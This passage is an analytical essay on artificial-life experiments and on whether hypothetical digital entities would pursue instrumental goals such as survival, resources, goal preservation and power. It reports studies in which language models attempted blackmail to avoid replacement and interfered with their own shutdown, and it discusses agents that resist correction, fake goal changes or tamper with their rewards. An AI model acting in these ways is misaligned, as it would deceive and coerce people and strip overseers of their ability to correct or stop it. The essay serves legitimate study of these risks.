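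Avida, a later system, also usually starts from a hand-written ancestor, but it gives programs extra processing time for performing logical operations. *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (Lenski, Ofria and colleagues, 2003) reports an experiment that began with a 50-instruction program that could replicate but perform no logic. The researchers rewarded nine operations and gave the largest reward for the hardest, EQU, which compares two strings of bits and marks where they match. EQU evolved in 23 of 50 populations. In the population they studied most closely, it depended on an earlier mutation that had cut the program's fitness by more than half.

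Parasites in Avida have a different origin from Ray's. *Time-travelling pathogens and their risk to ecological communities* explains that the system keeps free-living programs and parasites separate, and neither can evolve into the other. They still affect each other's evolution. Zaman, Meyer and colleagues (2014) found that coevolution with parasites can produce more complex traits in their hosts (*Coevolution Drives the Emergence of Complex Traits and Promotes Evolvability*).

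Avida's designers wrote its ancestral replicator by hand because they assumed one would never arise by chance. If only one 15-instruction program could replicate, a thousand processors each testing a million programs a second would need about 50,000 years to find it. But *From Entropy to Information* (2015) reports that a random search of a billion 15-instruction programs found 58 replicators. An exhaustive search in *Origin of life in a digital microcosm* (2017) found that the smallest replicators have eight instructions. The frequency of replicators depends on the instruction set, which *Does self-replication imply evolvability?* (2015) compares to a chemistry, and Avida's instruction set has changed since 1993.

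### What nature would have to supply

All of these experiments start with a computer. Ray classed the memory, processor and operating system as the non-living environment of his programs, which is reasonable for studying evolution but leaves out the hardest part of an origin. A replicator in BFF can be a dozen or so bytes long because the processor already defines what each byte does. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) contrasts this with von Neumann's cellular automata, where the underlying rules are fairly simple and the replicator has to contain its own constructor. For a replicator to arise without a maker, nature would have to provide four things that the computer provides in these experiments.

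It would need discrete states that stay put. Two states of a physical memory are stable if an energy barrier E separates them and is much larger than the typical thermal energy kT, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T the temperature. The average time before heat flips the memory is roughly

t₀ × e^(E/kT)

where t₀ is the time between attempts, about 10⁻¹³ seconds for atoms vibrating in a solid. A barrier of 30 kT lasts about a second, and one of 60 kT about 360,000 years. At room temperature 60 kT is less than half the energy of a typical bond between carbon atoms, so cool matter has plenty of suitable states.

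Copying also has to be accurate enough. Suppose a replicator has n symbols, copies each wrongly with probability ε, and makes R copies of itself before it breaks down. If any error is fatal, its lineage grows only when R(1 − ε)ⁿ is greater than 1, which limits n to about (ln R)/ε. With two copies and an error rate of 1%, the limit is about 69 symbols. With two copies and a million symbols, the error rate must be below about one in 1.4 million. The limit is higher if some errors are harmless, but a long replicator still needs either very accurate copying or error correction, and a first replicator would probably have neither.

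A lasting flow of energy is the easiest item to find, because every star provides one, but it is poor evidence of anything lifelike. *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026) discusses binary stars in which one star draws energy from its companion and expels waste in jets or novas. These systems fit a general description of metabolism, as does a candle flame.

Last, the stored symbols must direct the construction of something. A pattern that only gets copied can't improve its own copying, so selection has little effect. In cells, ribosomes read the genes, but the genes specify the ribosomes, so it is hard to see how either came first. Ray's programs suggest a partial solution. He compared them to a hypothetical early stage of life in which RNA molecules both stored the information and did the chemical work, so no separate reader was necessary.

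### Crystals, dust and stars

In the 1960s the chemist Graham Cairns-Smith suggested that life began with mineral crystals. Clay crystals contain irregular patterns, and the University of Bradford's *From crystals to cancer* describes how a "daughter" grown from a fragment can inherit its parent's pattern, along with any changes that arose during growth. These properties are generally accepted. Crystals therefore have stable states and can copy a pattern, which is more than von Neumann credited them with in his remark about crystals.

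How accurately crystals copy is less clear. In *Test of Cairns-Smith's 'crystals-as-genes' hypothesis* (2007), Bullard, Freudenthal and colleagues split "mother" crystals, grew daughters from the pieces, and used luminescent dyes to compare their growth patterns. They ended by calling for a molecular explanation of how dislocations form. Dislocations are faults in a crystal's regular arrangement, and a new one in a crystal gene would be a copying error.

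*The Origin of Life*, a website that defends the clay theory, argues that heredity in clay has better support than heredity in any organic material likely to have existed before life. It also quotes Christopher Wills and Jeffrey Bada's objection that minerals can't carry enough information for even the most primitive life. Even if the website is right about heredity, clay falls far short of the fourth requirement, that a pattern of faults affect its surroundings in ways that help it spread. Cairns-Smith himself didn't expect crystals to get very far alone. In *Life's Crystal Code* he describes their evolution as a simpler kind that came first and led to the production of today's molecules of life.

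Dusty plasma is a gas of charged particles with small solid grains floating in it. In 2007 Vadim Tsytovich and colleagues simulated these grains, and Physics World reports that under certain conditions the grains joined into double helices and the helices divided into two identical copies. The group proposed that abrupt changes in a helix's structure could store information, and considered the helices candidates for inorganic life.

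The dividing helices come from simulations, and the structures people have observed are more modest. Plasma crystals, which are regular arrangements of charged grains, form in laboratories, and Physics World describes astronauts seeing them in near-weightlessness on the International Space Station. *Cell-like space charge configurations formed by selforganization in laboratory* (2007) describes another observed plasma structure, with a boundary somewhat like a cell's, but leaves any connection with the origin of life to future experiments. A helix that stores a mark and splits in two would meet some of the listed requirements. The mark would still need to determine what gets built, and the helix would need to be copied accurately over many generations despite constant particle collisions.

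Information is much harder to preserve inside a star. At the Sun's centre, the thermal energy kT is about 1,300 electronvolts, hundreds of times the energy of a chemical bond, so no molecule survives. Anchordoqui and Chudnovsky (2020), in *Can Self-Replicating Species Flourish in the Interior of a Star?*, propose different building blocks. According to Futurism, these are cosmic strings, which are one-dimensional structures, and monopoles, which are particles with only one magnetic pole. They would link into increasingly complex structures that survive very briefly compared with the star, but long enough to reproduce.

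This is all conjecture, since nobody has detected a cosmic string or a monopole, let alone a chain of them that copies itself. Energy is the only item on the list that a star clearly supplies. ScienceAlert reported in 2020 that the two physicists still had simulations to develop. The physicists suggested that such life might make its star cool faster than models predict, but Universe Today points out that there are ordinary explanations for the stars that do.

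### Life of another chemistry

Life on Earth, which stores its symbols in DNA, is the only natural system known to meet all four requirements. A digital replicator has therefore arisen naturally at least once, in the form of the biological life that people usually contrast with machines.

A natural system that met the listed requirements in some other material would probably count as life too. Ray called a system living if it replicates itself and can evolve without a fixed limit, and his definition doesn't mention carbon. Cronin, Krasnogor and colleagues (2006), in *The imitation game*, note that no universally acceptable definition of life exists, so anyone who prefers a narrower one can disagree. But on Ray's definition, an intelligence that evolved among crystals or plasma helices would run on living hardware and so wouldn't be a machine in the sense used here. This affects how to count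 such an intelligence more than how it would behave. It belongs with the biological civilisations in Dick's ratio, as a possible maker of machines.

Such a replicator would also have to become intelligent, which replication doesn't guarantee. Tierra's fastest replicators were small because selection favoured quick copying. In *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup*, Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues (2026) tested how replication relates to function, using 524,288 random 32-byte programs written in the machine code of the Z80, an early microprocessor. They divided the programs into 32 groups and gave each group a polynomial to calculate. A program that got the right answers had a 100% chance of interacting with another, less a small penalty for slow calculation, while one that failed had a 30% chance.

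The first replicators to spread used all 32 bytes for copying, and the number of polynomials solved fell. It recovered when a compact replicator took over that used the Z80's built-in instruction for copying a block of memory, which left room for calculation. Yet programs solved more of the hard problems when the experimenters made the computer do the copying than when the programs had to copy themselves. Such a small memory exaggerates the conflict between copying and calculation, since copying code would take up very little of a large mind's memory. The effect of the reward is harder to dismiss, because these programs evolved to calculate when calculation gained them more chances to reproduce, and a crystal or a plasma might offer no such advantage for a very long time. Lehman College, where Anchordoqui and Chudnovsky work, describes their star creatures as possibly intelligent and even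 technologically advanced, but reproducing rapidly would make them so only if intelligence helped them copy themselves.

A digital entity could more plausibly arise without a designer on computers that somebody built for another purpose. Ray confined his evolving programs to a virtual machine because on real machines they might become a virus that was hard to eradicate. He also suspected that ordinary machine code was too brittle to evolve much, since almost any change breaks it. The Z80 experiments show that replicators can arise and improve in a real processor's instruction set, at least in an emulator that confines random programs to their own small memory. Nobody would have written the first ancestor of such an entity, but a biological civilisation would still have built the entity's memory, processor and power supply.

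## Which instrumental goals it would pursue

We don't know what final goals a digital entity we have never encountered would have. Several philosophers and computer scientists argue that we could still predict some of its behaviour, because certain instrumental goals help with almost any final goal. Critics reply that the usual arguments prove much less than that. The two sides agree on more of the mathematics than you would expect from their conclusions.

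### Intelligence and final goals

The argument usually starts from the orthogonality thesis. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) argues that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. He uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. A machine could be extremely skilled in this sense and only calculate digits of pi or count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay.

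Bostrom argues that a machine could be highly intelligent without working out what is really worth doing. Even if there are moral facts that motivate anyone who fully understands them, he says, a machine could plan superbly and still lack whatever faculty it needs to understand them. This argument depends on his narrow definition of intelligence as skill at planning, which suits the purpose because planning skill is what matters for predicting what a machine could bring about.

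The thesis has small exceptions. A very simple mind can't hold a complicated goal, and a mind that urgently wanted to be stupid wouldn't stay intelligent for long. A more serious limitation is that the thesis concerns which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, and possible combinations may still be rare. Makers choose or train their machines' goals. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, considers it a fair point that a machine trained for a task is more likely to want to do that task than some arbitrary thing, though he sets the point aside for the sake of argument.

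Bostrom describes three ways to predict what a superintelligent machine would want. We could predict its goals from what its designers intended, if we trust their competence, or from the biological mind they copied it from. Both require information about the makers, which we don't have for an entity from another star. The third way is to look for instrumental goals that it would have whatever its final goal was.

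### The five usual candidates

Omohundro (2008) argued that goal-seeking systems would have "drives" to understand and improve their own operation, to protect their goals and their ways of measuring success, to protect themselves, and to acquire resources and use them efficiently. Bostrom reworked this into the instrumental convergence thesis: some things would improve an agent's chances of achieving a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents would probably pursue them. He lists five: survival, keeping one's final goals, better reasoning, better technology and more resources. He avoids the word "drive" because it suggests an urge. People don't normally feel an urge to file a tax return, but they do it because the trouble from not filing would interfere with almost everything else they want.

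An entity with a goal for the future can usually do more to achieve it if it still exists. An animal has to keep its one body alive to do this, but for a digital entity an exact duplicate works just as well. Suppose each copy could finish the job alone and has an independent 10% chance of failing. Destroying the only copy raises the chance of failure from 10% to 100%, while destroying one of six raises the chance that all fail from one in a million to one in 100,000. An entity with many copies therefore has little instrumental reason to defend any particular one. Bostrom suggests that for software of this kind, the continuation of its goals may be a key part of survival.

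An entity would keep its goals for a similar reason. Suppose it wants to survey stars and considers an edit that would make it want to compose music instead. It judges the edit by its current goal, predicts that it would survey very few stars as a composer, and rejects the edit. This applies only to final goals, since a sensible agent changes its instrumental goals whenever it learns something relevant. Bostrom also allows exceptions. An entity might adopt keeping promises as a final goal so that others will trade with it, or delete part of a goal that uses too much storage for how little it is likely to matter. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* argues that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to keep its goals. Even if that is right, an entity that ranks edits by their predicted results would still reject most changes to its final goals. This doesn't settle whether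 those goals would stay fixed over many copies.

Better reasoning produces better plans, and in standard models free information never has negative value, because an agent can always ignore it. *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) argues that systems become more and more rational as they gain resources, because every irrationality is an opportunity for improvement. Bostrom is more cautious, because inconsistent beliefs do an agent very little harm if nobody is around to exploit them, and thinking takes time and memory. His example is the sea squirt larva, which swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and then digests part of its own brain. A digital entity with a simple job in a quiet place could similarly discard some of its ability to reason.

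Better technology lets an entity build more with less material and energy. Bostrom expects an agent without serious rivals to perfect whatever technology would help it shape the world, probably including von Neumann probes. It might not develop a technology that would take more resources than it was worth or threaten the agent's own stability. The risk to stability seems particularly relevant to an entity made of many copies, which might not want to invent tools that would help some of them rebel.

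With more resources, an entity can run more computers, keep more backups and build stronger defences. Bostrom argues that even an entity that cared only about its home planet would have reason to gather matter from elsewhere, both to calculate better ways of running the planet and to protect it. He adds that this could take very few resources at the start, because one successful self-replicating probe could begin an expansion that supplies its own resources. A latecomer would need much more, since others might already hold everything within reach.

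### Does replication belong on the list?

Neither list includes replication as a separate goal, although Bostrom's argument about easily acquired resources relies on it. Whether it should be listed separately depends on what the copies are for.

An entity that wants copies only as backups needs few of them. Suppose again that each copy has an independent 10% chance of failing, and that achieving the goal is worth a million times the resources needed to make a copy. By reducing the risk that every copy fails, the sixth copy adds nine times the value of the resources it uses. The seventh adds only 0.9 times their value, so the entity should stop at six. If the goal were worth a billion times the resources needed to make a copy, it should stop at nine. As with redundant memory, this works only if the copies fail independently.

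An entity that wants to survey as many stars as possible has reason to keep copying itself until stars or materials run short.

Coordination can impose an earlier limit. If every copy has to agree with every other, n copies form n(n − 1)/2 pairs that must stay in agreement, which is 45 pairs for ten copies and 499,500 for a thousand. In the survey example, the benefit of copying grows at most in proportion to n, while the work of maintaining agreement grows roughly as n², so eventually another copy does more harm than good. The entity could instead let its copies work alone, but they might come to disagree.

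Copying is a mistake for some final goals. An entity that wants to be the only one of its kind defeats that goal with its first copy. If an entity wants to own the largest telescope in the Galaxy, and doesn't count a copy's ownership as its own, a copy with the same program will want the telescope for itself.

Replication is therefore best seen as a common means to survival and resources, and as a weaker candidate for an instrumental goal than either. A few copies would help with most goals, but unlimited copying helps mainly with goals that can always use more.

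### Limited and unlimited final goals

Calculating the digits of pi is an unlimited goal, because there is always another digit and more computers would find it sooner. Making 32 paperclips seems like a limited goal, because the machine would presumably stop once it had made them.

Bostrom points out that a machine with a limited goal might not stop after meeting it. A machine that maximises the probability of having made exactly 32 good paperclips can never be completely sure that it has. It could count them again, then build a better instrument to check the count. Each test raises the probability by less than the last, but if testing uses up nothing the machine cares about, any increase is enough reason to continue.

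A small penalty for each test would limit the machine's behaviour, which the small target alone does not. Suppose the machine starts with a 1% doubt, each test removes 90% of the remaining doubt, and the penalty is one billionth of the value of success. The seventh test is worth about nine times the penalty, but the eighth is worth slightly less than the penalty, so the machine stops after seven.

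A deadline can have the same effect. Gallow imagines a superintelligent machine whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk from the grocery store as soon as possible. Inventing advanced technology or hoarding resources would only delay the delivery. So a designer who wanted a modest entity would need to give it both a modest target and a reason to stop, such as a deadline or a dislike of using resources. We can't tell how many designers would do this.

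### A theorem about keeping options open

These derivations are plausible, but each relies on a few chosen examples. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) looked for something they could prove about most goals.

Suppose a machine has to choose between two doors. One leads to permanent shutdown. The other leads to a hall, from which the machine can reach any one of three other outcomes and stay there. Suppose also that only the final outcome matters to the machine, and that each of the four has an independent random value between 0 and 1. Each is equally likely to have the highest value, so shutdown is best in only one case in four. In the rest, the machine should choose the hall, even though nobody gave it a desire to survive.

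Turner and colleagues measure how much a position lets an agent achieve by its power:

Power(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here s is the agent's current state and R(s) is the reward for being in it. V* is the greatest total reward the agent can collect from s onwards, and γ, between 0 and 1, is the weight it gives to each later step compared with the one before. E means the average over all the reward functions the agent might have. Subtracting R(s) leaves out the reward for the current state, and the fraction in front converts the total into an average per step. In the example, shutdown has a power of 1/2, the average of one random value between 0 and 1. The hall has a power of 3/4, the average of the highest of three such values.

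The theorem doesn't require evenly spread random values. Any four different values can be assigned to the four outcomes in 24 ways. Six put the highest value on shutdown, and 18 put it on one of the outcomes beyond the hall. Turner and colleagues essentially use "most" to mean that, whichever values you start with, at least as many rearrangements favour the choice with more options as favour the other one. The theorem applies if the larger set of possible futures contains a relabelled copy of the smaller one and the agent has no other route to either set.

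Whether an agent avoids shutdown also depends on how patient it is. An agent that cares only about the next step compares shutdown with being in the hall and ignores where the hall leads. If the values of those two options are random, it is equally likely to prefer either. A digital entity that expects to last a billion years would presumably be patient, but its final goal might give little weight to the distant future.

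Seeking more power isn't always optimal, even for a patient agent. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) describes a small environment in which one move leads to a state with a power of 3/4 and another to a state with a power of 2/3. The move to the higher-power state is optimal for only a third of random reward functions, because it can be a detour.

The spread of goals has a large effect on the result. These are the chances that shutdown is best in the two-door example under different assumptions:

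| Assumption about the values | Shutdown is best |
|---|---|
| All four are independent and between 0 and 1 | 25% |
| The three outcomes beyond the hall always have the same value as each other | 50% |
| Shutdown's value is between 0.5 and 1.5 instead | 73% |
| Each of the three outcomes comes in 1,000 versions with independent values | 0.03% |

The last row shows how much the result depends on what counts as a separate outcome. Thorstad (2026) bases an objection on this in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the machine can never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. Engineers could then make a machine harmless by offering it Dreamland. Someone could reply that an intelligent machine would see Dreamland's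 states as practically the same and value them about equally, but this reply gives up the assumption that made ordinary shutdown look so unattractive.

This is a good objection to using the theorem as a forecast, but it doesn't affect the proof. Turner and colleagues say they expect future work to extend their theory from optimal behaviour to the behaviour that real systems learn.

### From useful to pursued

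Thorstad also argues that Bostrom's thesis runs together claims of very different strength. He separates three:

1. Some things would improve the chances of achieving a wide range of final goals.
2. A wide range of intelligent agents would probably pursue those things.
3. They would pursue them to a degree that, if they succeeded, would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, so the first claim is true of him and money. The second is also true, since he hopes to receive a salary every month. But he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. For the third claim to be true, he would have to want money much more than everything he would destroy to get it. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make a similar point about countries. A state that seeks power may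 still choose not to destroy its competitors, because it cares at least a little about the welfare of the people who live there.

Even without moral scruples, one of the first two claims can be true and the other false, because pursuing a goal has drawbacks. Gallow thinks that being a billionaire might help him, but he won't try to become one because he would rather keep the time it would take. Some people have replied that a superintelligent machine would face much smaller drawbacks in acquiring resources and technology. He answers that a drawback is something the agent doesn't want, so calling it small assumes something about the machine's desires. This seems only half right. How much the machine minds using time and energy depends on its desires, but the amount a project takes does not, and better technology can reduce it.

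Thorstad's other main objection is that some rearrangements of an agent's values are unlikely to occur. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers gives another possible set of values, but he doesn't think he could easily have ended up with it. Similarly, he argues, even if most rearrangements of a machine's values favour avoiding shutdown, that doesn't make a reasonably well-trained machine likely to avoid it.

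The objection is strongest for machines whose training we know something about. A digital entity's values wouldn't be random either, since its makers would have shaped them, but we don't know what those makers were aiming for. Treating its goals as random might therefore be a reasonable way to represent our ignorance, even though it poorly describes how anyone would build such an entity.

Gallow works out what a machine with random desires would choose. He lets the machine care about how it reaches a result as well as the result itself, since a machine that loves calculating pi might not want to stop to conquer anything. In a single choice between two acts, random desires are equally likely to favour either, even if one brings resources or protects the machine's life. With n acts available, each has at least a 1/2ⁿ⁻¹ chance of being chosen, which is at least 25% for three acts.

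He still finds three biases. The first is towards acts that leave less to chance. When you average over many possible outcomes, the good and bad ones tend to cancel, so a gamble rarely looks very good or very bad. If desires follow a bell curve, the spread of an act's possible expected values is proportional to the square root of the sum of its squared outcome probabilities. This square root is 1 for a certain outcome and about 0.71 for a coin toss, so the certain outcome is more often the best or the worst of several options. The second bias is towards keeping one's desires, at least in many simple decisions, which supports one item on Bostrom's list.

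The third bias is towards acts that allow more choices later, and Gallow's arithmetic is much the same as in the two-door example. A machine that can take a prize now or wait for others compares one random value with the highest of several, so it will usually wait. But Gallow denies that this is a bias towards survival. He imagines a machine that can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette. If it plays and survives, it faces the same choice again. With ten rounds available, the machine has 11 possible plans, and only one takes the safe option at the start. If the plans are otherwise equally attractive, the machine will probably play.

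The game is artificial, because staying alive normally leads to more choices than risking death does. But it shows that, depending on the environment, surviving and keeping options open can require different actions.

### When the prediction is most useful

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) argues that there is what he calls a grain of truth in the claim that agents would seek power. He assumes that an agent maximises expected utility, the probability-weighted average value of its outcomes, and that we know nothing about its goals except that it isn't indifferent to everything. He measures its power by the range of probability distributions over outcomes that it can bring about.

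An agent with random goals is more likely to choose one position over another if it offers everything the other does and more. If it expands the agent's options in every direction, the agent is almost certain to choose it. Survival usually qualifies, because a surviving agent can get roughly the same result as a dead one by doing nothing. So does free information, which the agent can ignore. Tarsney thinks the same reasoning gives some support to acquiring all-purpose resources such as energy, but only under a stronger idealisation.

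Gallow warns that defining power as the ability to get what you want without sacrifice makes its value trivial. Tarsney replies that his results are elementary but still have consequences, because an agent may make a sacrifice or take a risk to reach a more powerful position. Suppose its present position is worth 0.3, a more powerful one is worth 1, and a failed attempt leaves it with 0. It should attempt the change if the chance of failure is below 70%. If its present position is already worth 0.95, the chance of failure must be below 5%.

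Most real choices open some options and close others, and in such cases "more power" may have no clear meaning. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict the choices of agents with unknown goals. For example, an agent facing ten possible outcomes might have to choose between two positions. The first lets it rule out any one outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely. The second lets it raise the chance of any one outcome to 25%, leaving about 8% for each of the others. An agent that wants only to avoid one outcome should choose the first position, while an agent that wants only one outcome should choose the second, which gives it a 25% chance of success instead of 11%.

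The difficulty largely disappears near absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No agent can do better than that by its own standards. Near-absolute power is almost as good, so Tarsney expects it to tempt most agents that have a good chance of getting it, unless they are already satisfied or would have to give up a great deal to try. In a world of many strong agents, where nobody can get close to absolute power and trying is dangerous, he thinks we may learn relatively little from convergence.

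For a digital entity, this makes the prediction depend on what other entities are nearby. If it controlled an otherwise empty planetary system, it would have something like absolute power over a lot of matter, and we could be fairly confident that it would keep that power. It might settle for much less power if it were among hundreds of entities of similar strength.

Tarsney also considers whether a machine might dislike seeking power. He suggests that if we are ignorant of its goals, a dislike is no more likely than a liking, so the two roughly cancel and the overall tendency to seek power may remain. On the lack of exact probabilities, he notes that a 50% chance of power-seeking in the first superintelligent machine would be more than enough to worry about. That is a reason for caution on Earth, but a 50% chance tells us little about what most digital entities would do.

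### Self-preservation in language models

Language models provide some evidence about whether real machines behave this way. Thorstad told GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose only goal was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused on moral grounds. This shows that the model could recognise the problem, but an answer in a conversation is weak evidence of what a system would do when it is able to act.

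Lynch, Wright and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic tested actions more directly in 2025. For *Agentic Misalignment*, they put 16 models in charge of email at a fictional firm. Each model could read that an executive planned to replace it that afternoon and was having an affair. In the main version, where the model also had a goal that conflicted with the firm's new direction, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash attempted blackmail in 96% of runs and GPT-4.1 in 80%.

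The scenario made blackmail an unusually obvious move, so the models may have been continuing a story in which it seemed the expected next step. Some may also have recognised the test. Claude Opus 4 attempted blackmail in about 55% of runs when it stated that it thought the situation was real, compared with 6.5% when it stated that it was in an evaluation. This makes it less likely that the model was performing for the testers, although its statements about its beliefs may be unreliable. Most of the models also attempted blackmail in some runs when they faced replacement without any conflict over goals. Instrumental convergence doesn't explain this very well, since a successor with compatible goals could do the work instead. Imitation of human characters who fear death seems at least as good an explanation.

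Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish of Palisade Research reported a simpler test in *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models* (2025). A model worked through easy mathematics problems and learned partway through that the computer was about to shut it down. OpenAI's o3 interfered with the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs. It still interfered in 7 of 100 when the instructions told it to allow the shutdown.

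Another explanation for the resistance is that the models were confused about which instruction came first. When Rajamanoharan and Nanda, of Google DeepMind, repeated the test for *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025) and told the models plainly that shutdown took priority over finishing the problems, the resistance disappeared. In a later paper, the Palisade researchers varied the wording and found that some newer models still interfered with shutdown despite explicit instructions not to, in up to 97% of runs under certain conditions. Training that rewards a model for finishing tasks could also teach it to get around interruptions, without any general concern for its own survival.

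A habit of finishing tasks looks much like instrumental self-preservation from the outside, and both would make a machine harder to switch off. But a digital entity that resists shutdown only as a means to its goals should allow it when a reliable copy can take over, while one with a trained habit of resisting might still resist. The tests show that a machine can resist shutdown without anyone asking it to, although all of these models had learned from human writing.

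## Whether its goals would survive copying and self-modification

A digital entity that judges every edit by its present goals has good reason to keep them. But it might have to preserve them millions of times over billions of years, and goal drift could happen in three ways. The entity could change its goals on purpose, it could make mistakes when it copies itself, or copies with slightly different goals could spread faster than the others.

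### Three ways to judge an edit

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, turned Omohundro's argument for goal preservation into mathematics and found that it depends on how an agent evaluates the future. They compared three kinds of agent, all of them able to rewrite their own utility functions, which are the rules they use to score outcomes:

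- A realistic agent predicts how it would behave after an edit, and scores the results with the utility function it has now.
- A hedonistic agent scores the future with whatever utility function it will have by then.
- An ignorant agent uses its present utility function, but assumes that it will go on behaving as it does now whatever it edits.

Their example is a chess program with a bug in its text interface. By typing a certain command, the program can replace its utility function with one that always gives the highest score, 1. Suppose it wins 60% of its games now, and would win 5% after the edit because it would no longer care which moves it made. If a win scores 1 and anything else scores 0, the three agents would see the choice like this:

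| Agent | Score if it keeps its goal | Score if it makes the edit | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic | 0.6 | 0.05 | Keeps its goal |
| Hedonistic | 0.6 | 1 | Makes the edit |
| Ignorant | 0.6 | 0.6 | Indifferent |

The ignorant agent might therefore ruin itself by accident. Everitt and colleagues proved that if the realistic agent starts out choosing the best actions by its original utility function, every later version of it will do so too, in the situations it actually reaches. It may still rewrite itself, for example to run faster, but only in ways that are harmless by its original standard. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) gave an earlier proof, which assumed that the agent would modify itself only when it expected a definite gain. Everitt and colleagues' result holds even if the realistic agent chooses at random between equally good options.

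The proof assumes that the agent knows what every possible edit would do to it. No real machine knows that, so the theorem is best read as describing what a very competent entity would aim for.

This stability would also preserve the makers' mistakes, so an entity a billion years old could still be pursuing a goal its makers got wrong or never finished. Everitt and colleagues expect a realistic agent to resist if its makers give it the wrong goal and later try to correct it. They also expect trouble if the agent is meant to learn its goal gradually, because it would judge further learning by its first rough version of the goal and might switch the learning off.

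### Tampering with the reward

The chess program could also leave its utility function alone and alter the software that runs the chessboard so that it always reports a win. Everitt and colleagues note that their theorem doesn't rule this out.

Whether an entity would tamper in this way depends on what its goal refers to. Suppose its makers want stars surveyed, but build a machine that maximises the number of entries in its catalogue. It can then achieve its goal by writing false entries. The makers specified the wrong goal, so the problem arises even if the goal never drifts. If the goal refers to the stars themselves, the machine can predict that false entries would leave them unsurveyed, and has no reason to write any. *Model-based Utility Functions* proves that an agent of this second kind wouldn't edit its utility function so that it would be content to fool itself.

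The machine could still be misled by accident. It knows about distant stars only through its instruments, and a failed instrument can put false entries in its records as easily as a program that falsifies them can.

Everitt and colleagues describe two ways a hedonistic agent might behave after giving itself a perfect score. It might not care whether anyone shuts it down, or it might care only about surviving to enjoy the score. Both seem possible after tampering too. The second kind of agent would be dangerous to approach, but neither would have much reason to survey the next star. A few more copies might protect the score, but a content machine would gain nothing from a million. Tampering is therefore more likely to end an expansion than to redirect it.

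### Changing goals under pressure

A realistic agent will change its goals when doing so serves its current goals. Bostrom's example is promise-keeping, and Omohundro's is a desire for revenge. An entity that would retaliate even if doing so greatly harmed it is less likely to be attacked, provided its rivals know about this desire.

*An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Strong Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) gives three conditions that probably cover most cases in which an agent would change its own utility function. The agent must expect the change to serve its old goal better, it must care how others treat it, and others must be able to see at least part of its utility function.

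Suppose a machine whose goal is to survey stars meets a stronger neighbour that distrusts it. If it keeps its goal, it has a 30% chance of surviving to survey 1,000 stars, so it can expect to survey 300. If it rewrites itself to care about the neighbour's interests as well, it has a 95% chance of surviving to survey 700 stars, so it can expect to survey 665 and should rewrite itself. It will then really care about the neighbour, and won't necessarily want its old goal back when the danger has passed.

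Pretending to change goals would serve the old goal even better than changing, which is why the third condition matters. A digital entity could open its program for inspection more easily than a person could open their mind. But the neighbour would have to be sure that this was the program running, that there were no hidden copies elsewhere, and that no hidden instruction would restore the old goal later. Miller and colleagues introduce the problem with a story in which a machine that has changed its goal spends considerable effort searching itself for such an instruction, in case its earlier self planted one.

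Blackmail works similarly. Someone who can read an entity's goals might threaten to destroy everything it values unless it adopts different goals, and giving in could be the best choice by its present goals. The entity could defend itself in advance by giving itself a very strong dislike of yielding to blackmail and letting potential blackmailers see that dislike. An entity that had already lost a war would have fewer options, and might accept a partial rewriting of its goals to avoid destruction.

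Miller and colleagues conclude that the pressure on an entity to change its goals depends on how its power compares with that of its neighbours. An entity that is by far the strongest in its surroundings can ignore the pressure. One with a few powerful neighbours will probably make some changes. Among many equals, where doing slightly worse than the others is fatal, they think entities could under plausible conditions give up almost all of their original goals and end up with nearly the same ones. This would require entities to read each other's goals, and it isn't clear that entities from different stars could.

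### Trusting an improved successor

The entity has the same grounds for trusting an exact copy as for trusting itself, but an improved version is harder to trust because the entity has to predict what a more capable mind will do. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, which rewrites part of its own program only after proving that the rewrite is useful according to its current utility function.

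Mathematical logic limits what the entity can prove about its successor. Suppose the successor will act only when it has proved that an action is safe. The entity can't check all of those future proofs in advance, so it would like to prove in general that whatever the successor proves to be safe is safe. If the successor reasons from the same axioms, the entity would in effect be proving that its own proofs are reliable. Löb's theorem, from 1955, rules this out. A consistent system of axioms that includes ordinary arithmetic can prove "if P has a proof, then P is true" only for statements P that it can already prove. The entity could approve a successor with weaker axioms, but each later successor would then need weaker axioms than the one before it.

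It could avoid the problem by keeping the part that approves actions unchanged and improving only the parts that suggest them. Or it could accept strong evidence instead of proof, but then small risks add up. If each upgrade has a 0.1% chance of altering the goals unnoticed, there is a 37% chance that they are still intact after 1,000 upgrades. To be 99% sure after a million upgrades, it would need to keep the risk per upgrade below about one in 100 million.

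The total risk could be much smaller if better minds are also better at checking their upgrades. If the risk starts at 0.1% and halves with every upgrade, the risks of all future upgrades add up to only 0.2%. The entity might also run out of upgrades as it approaches the physical limits of computing. Most of the danger would then come early, when the entity is least able to check its own work.

### Errors in the stored program

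*AGI and Lock-in* (2022), a Forethought article by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, argues that advanced AI could keep a set of goals in force for an extremely long time. They think digital error correction would make errors in the stored goals very unlikely, even over billions of years.

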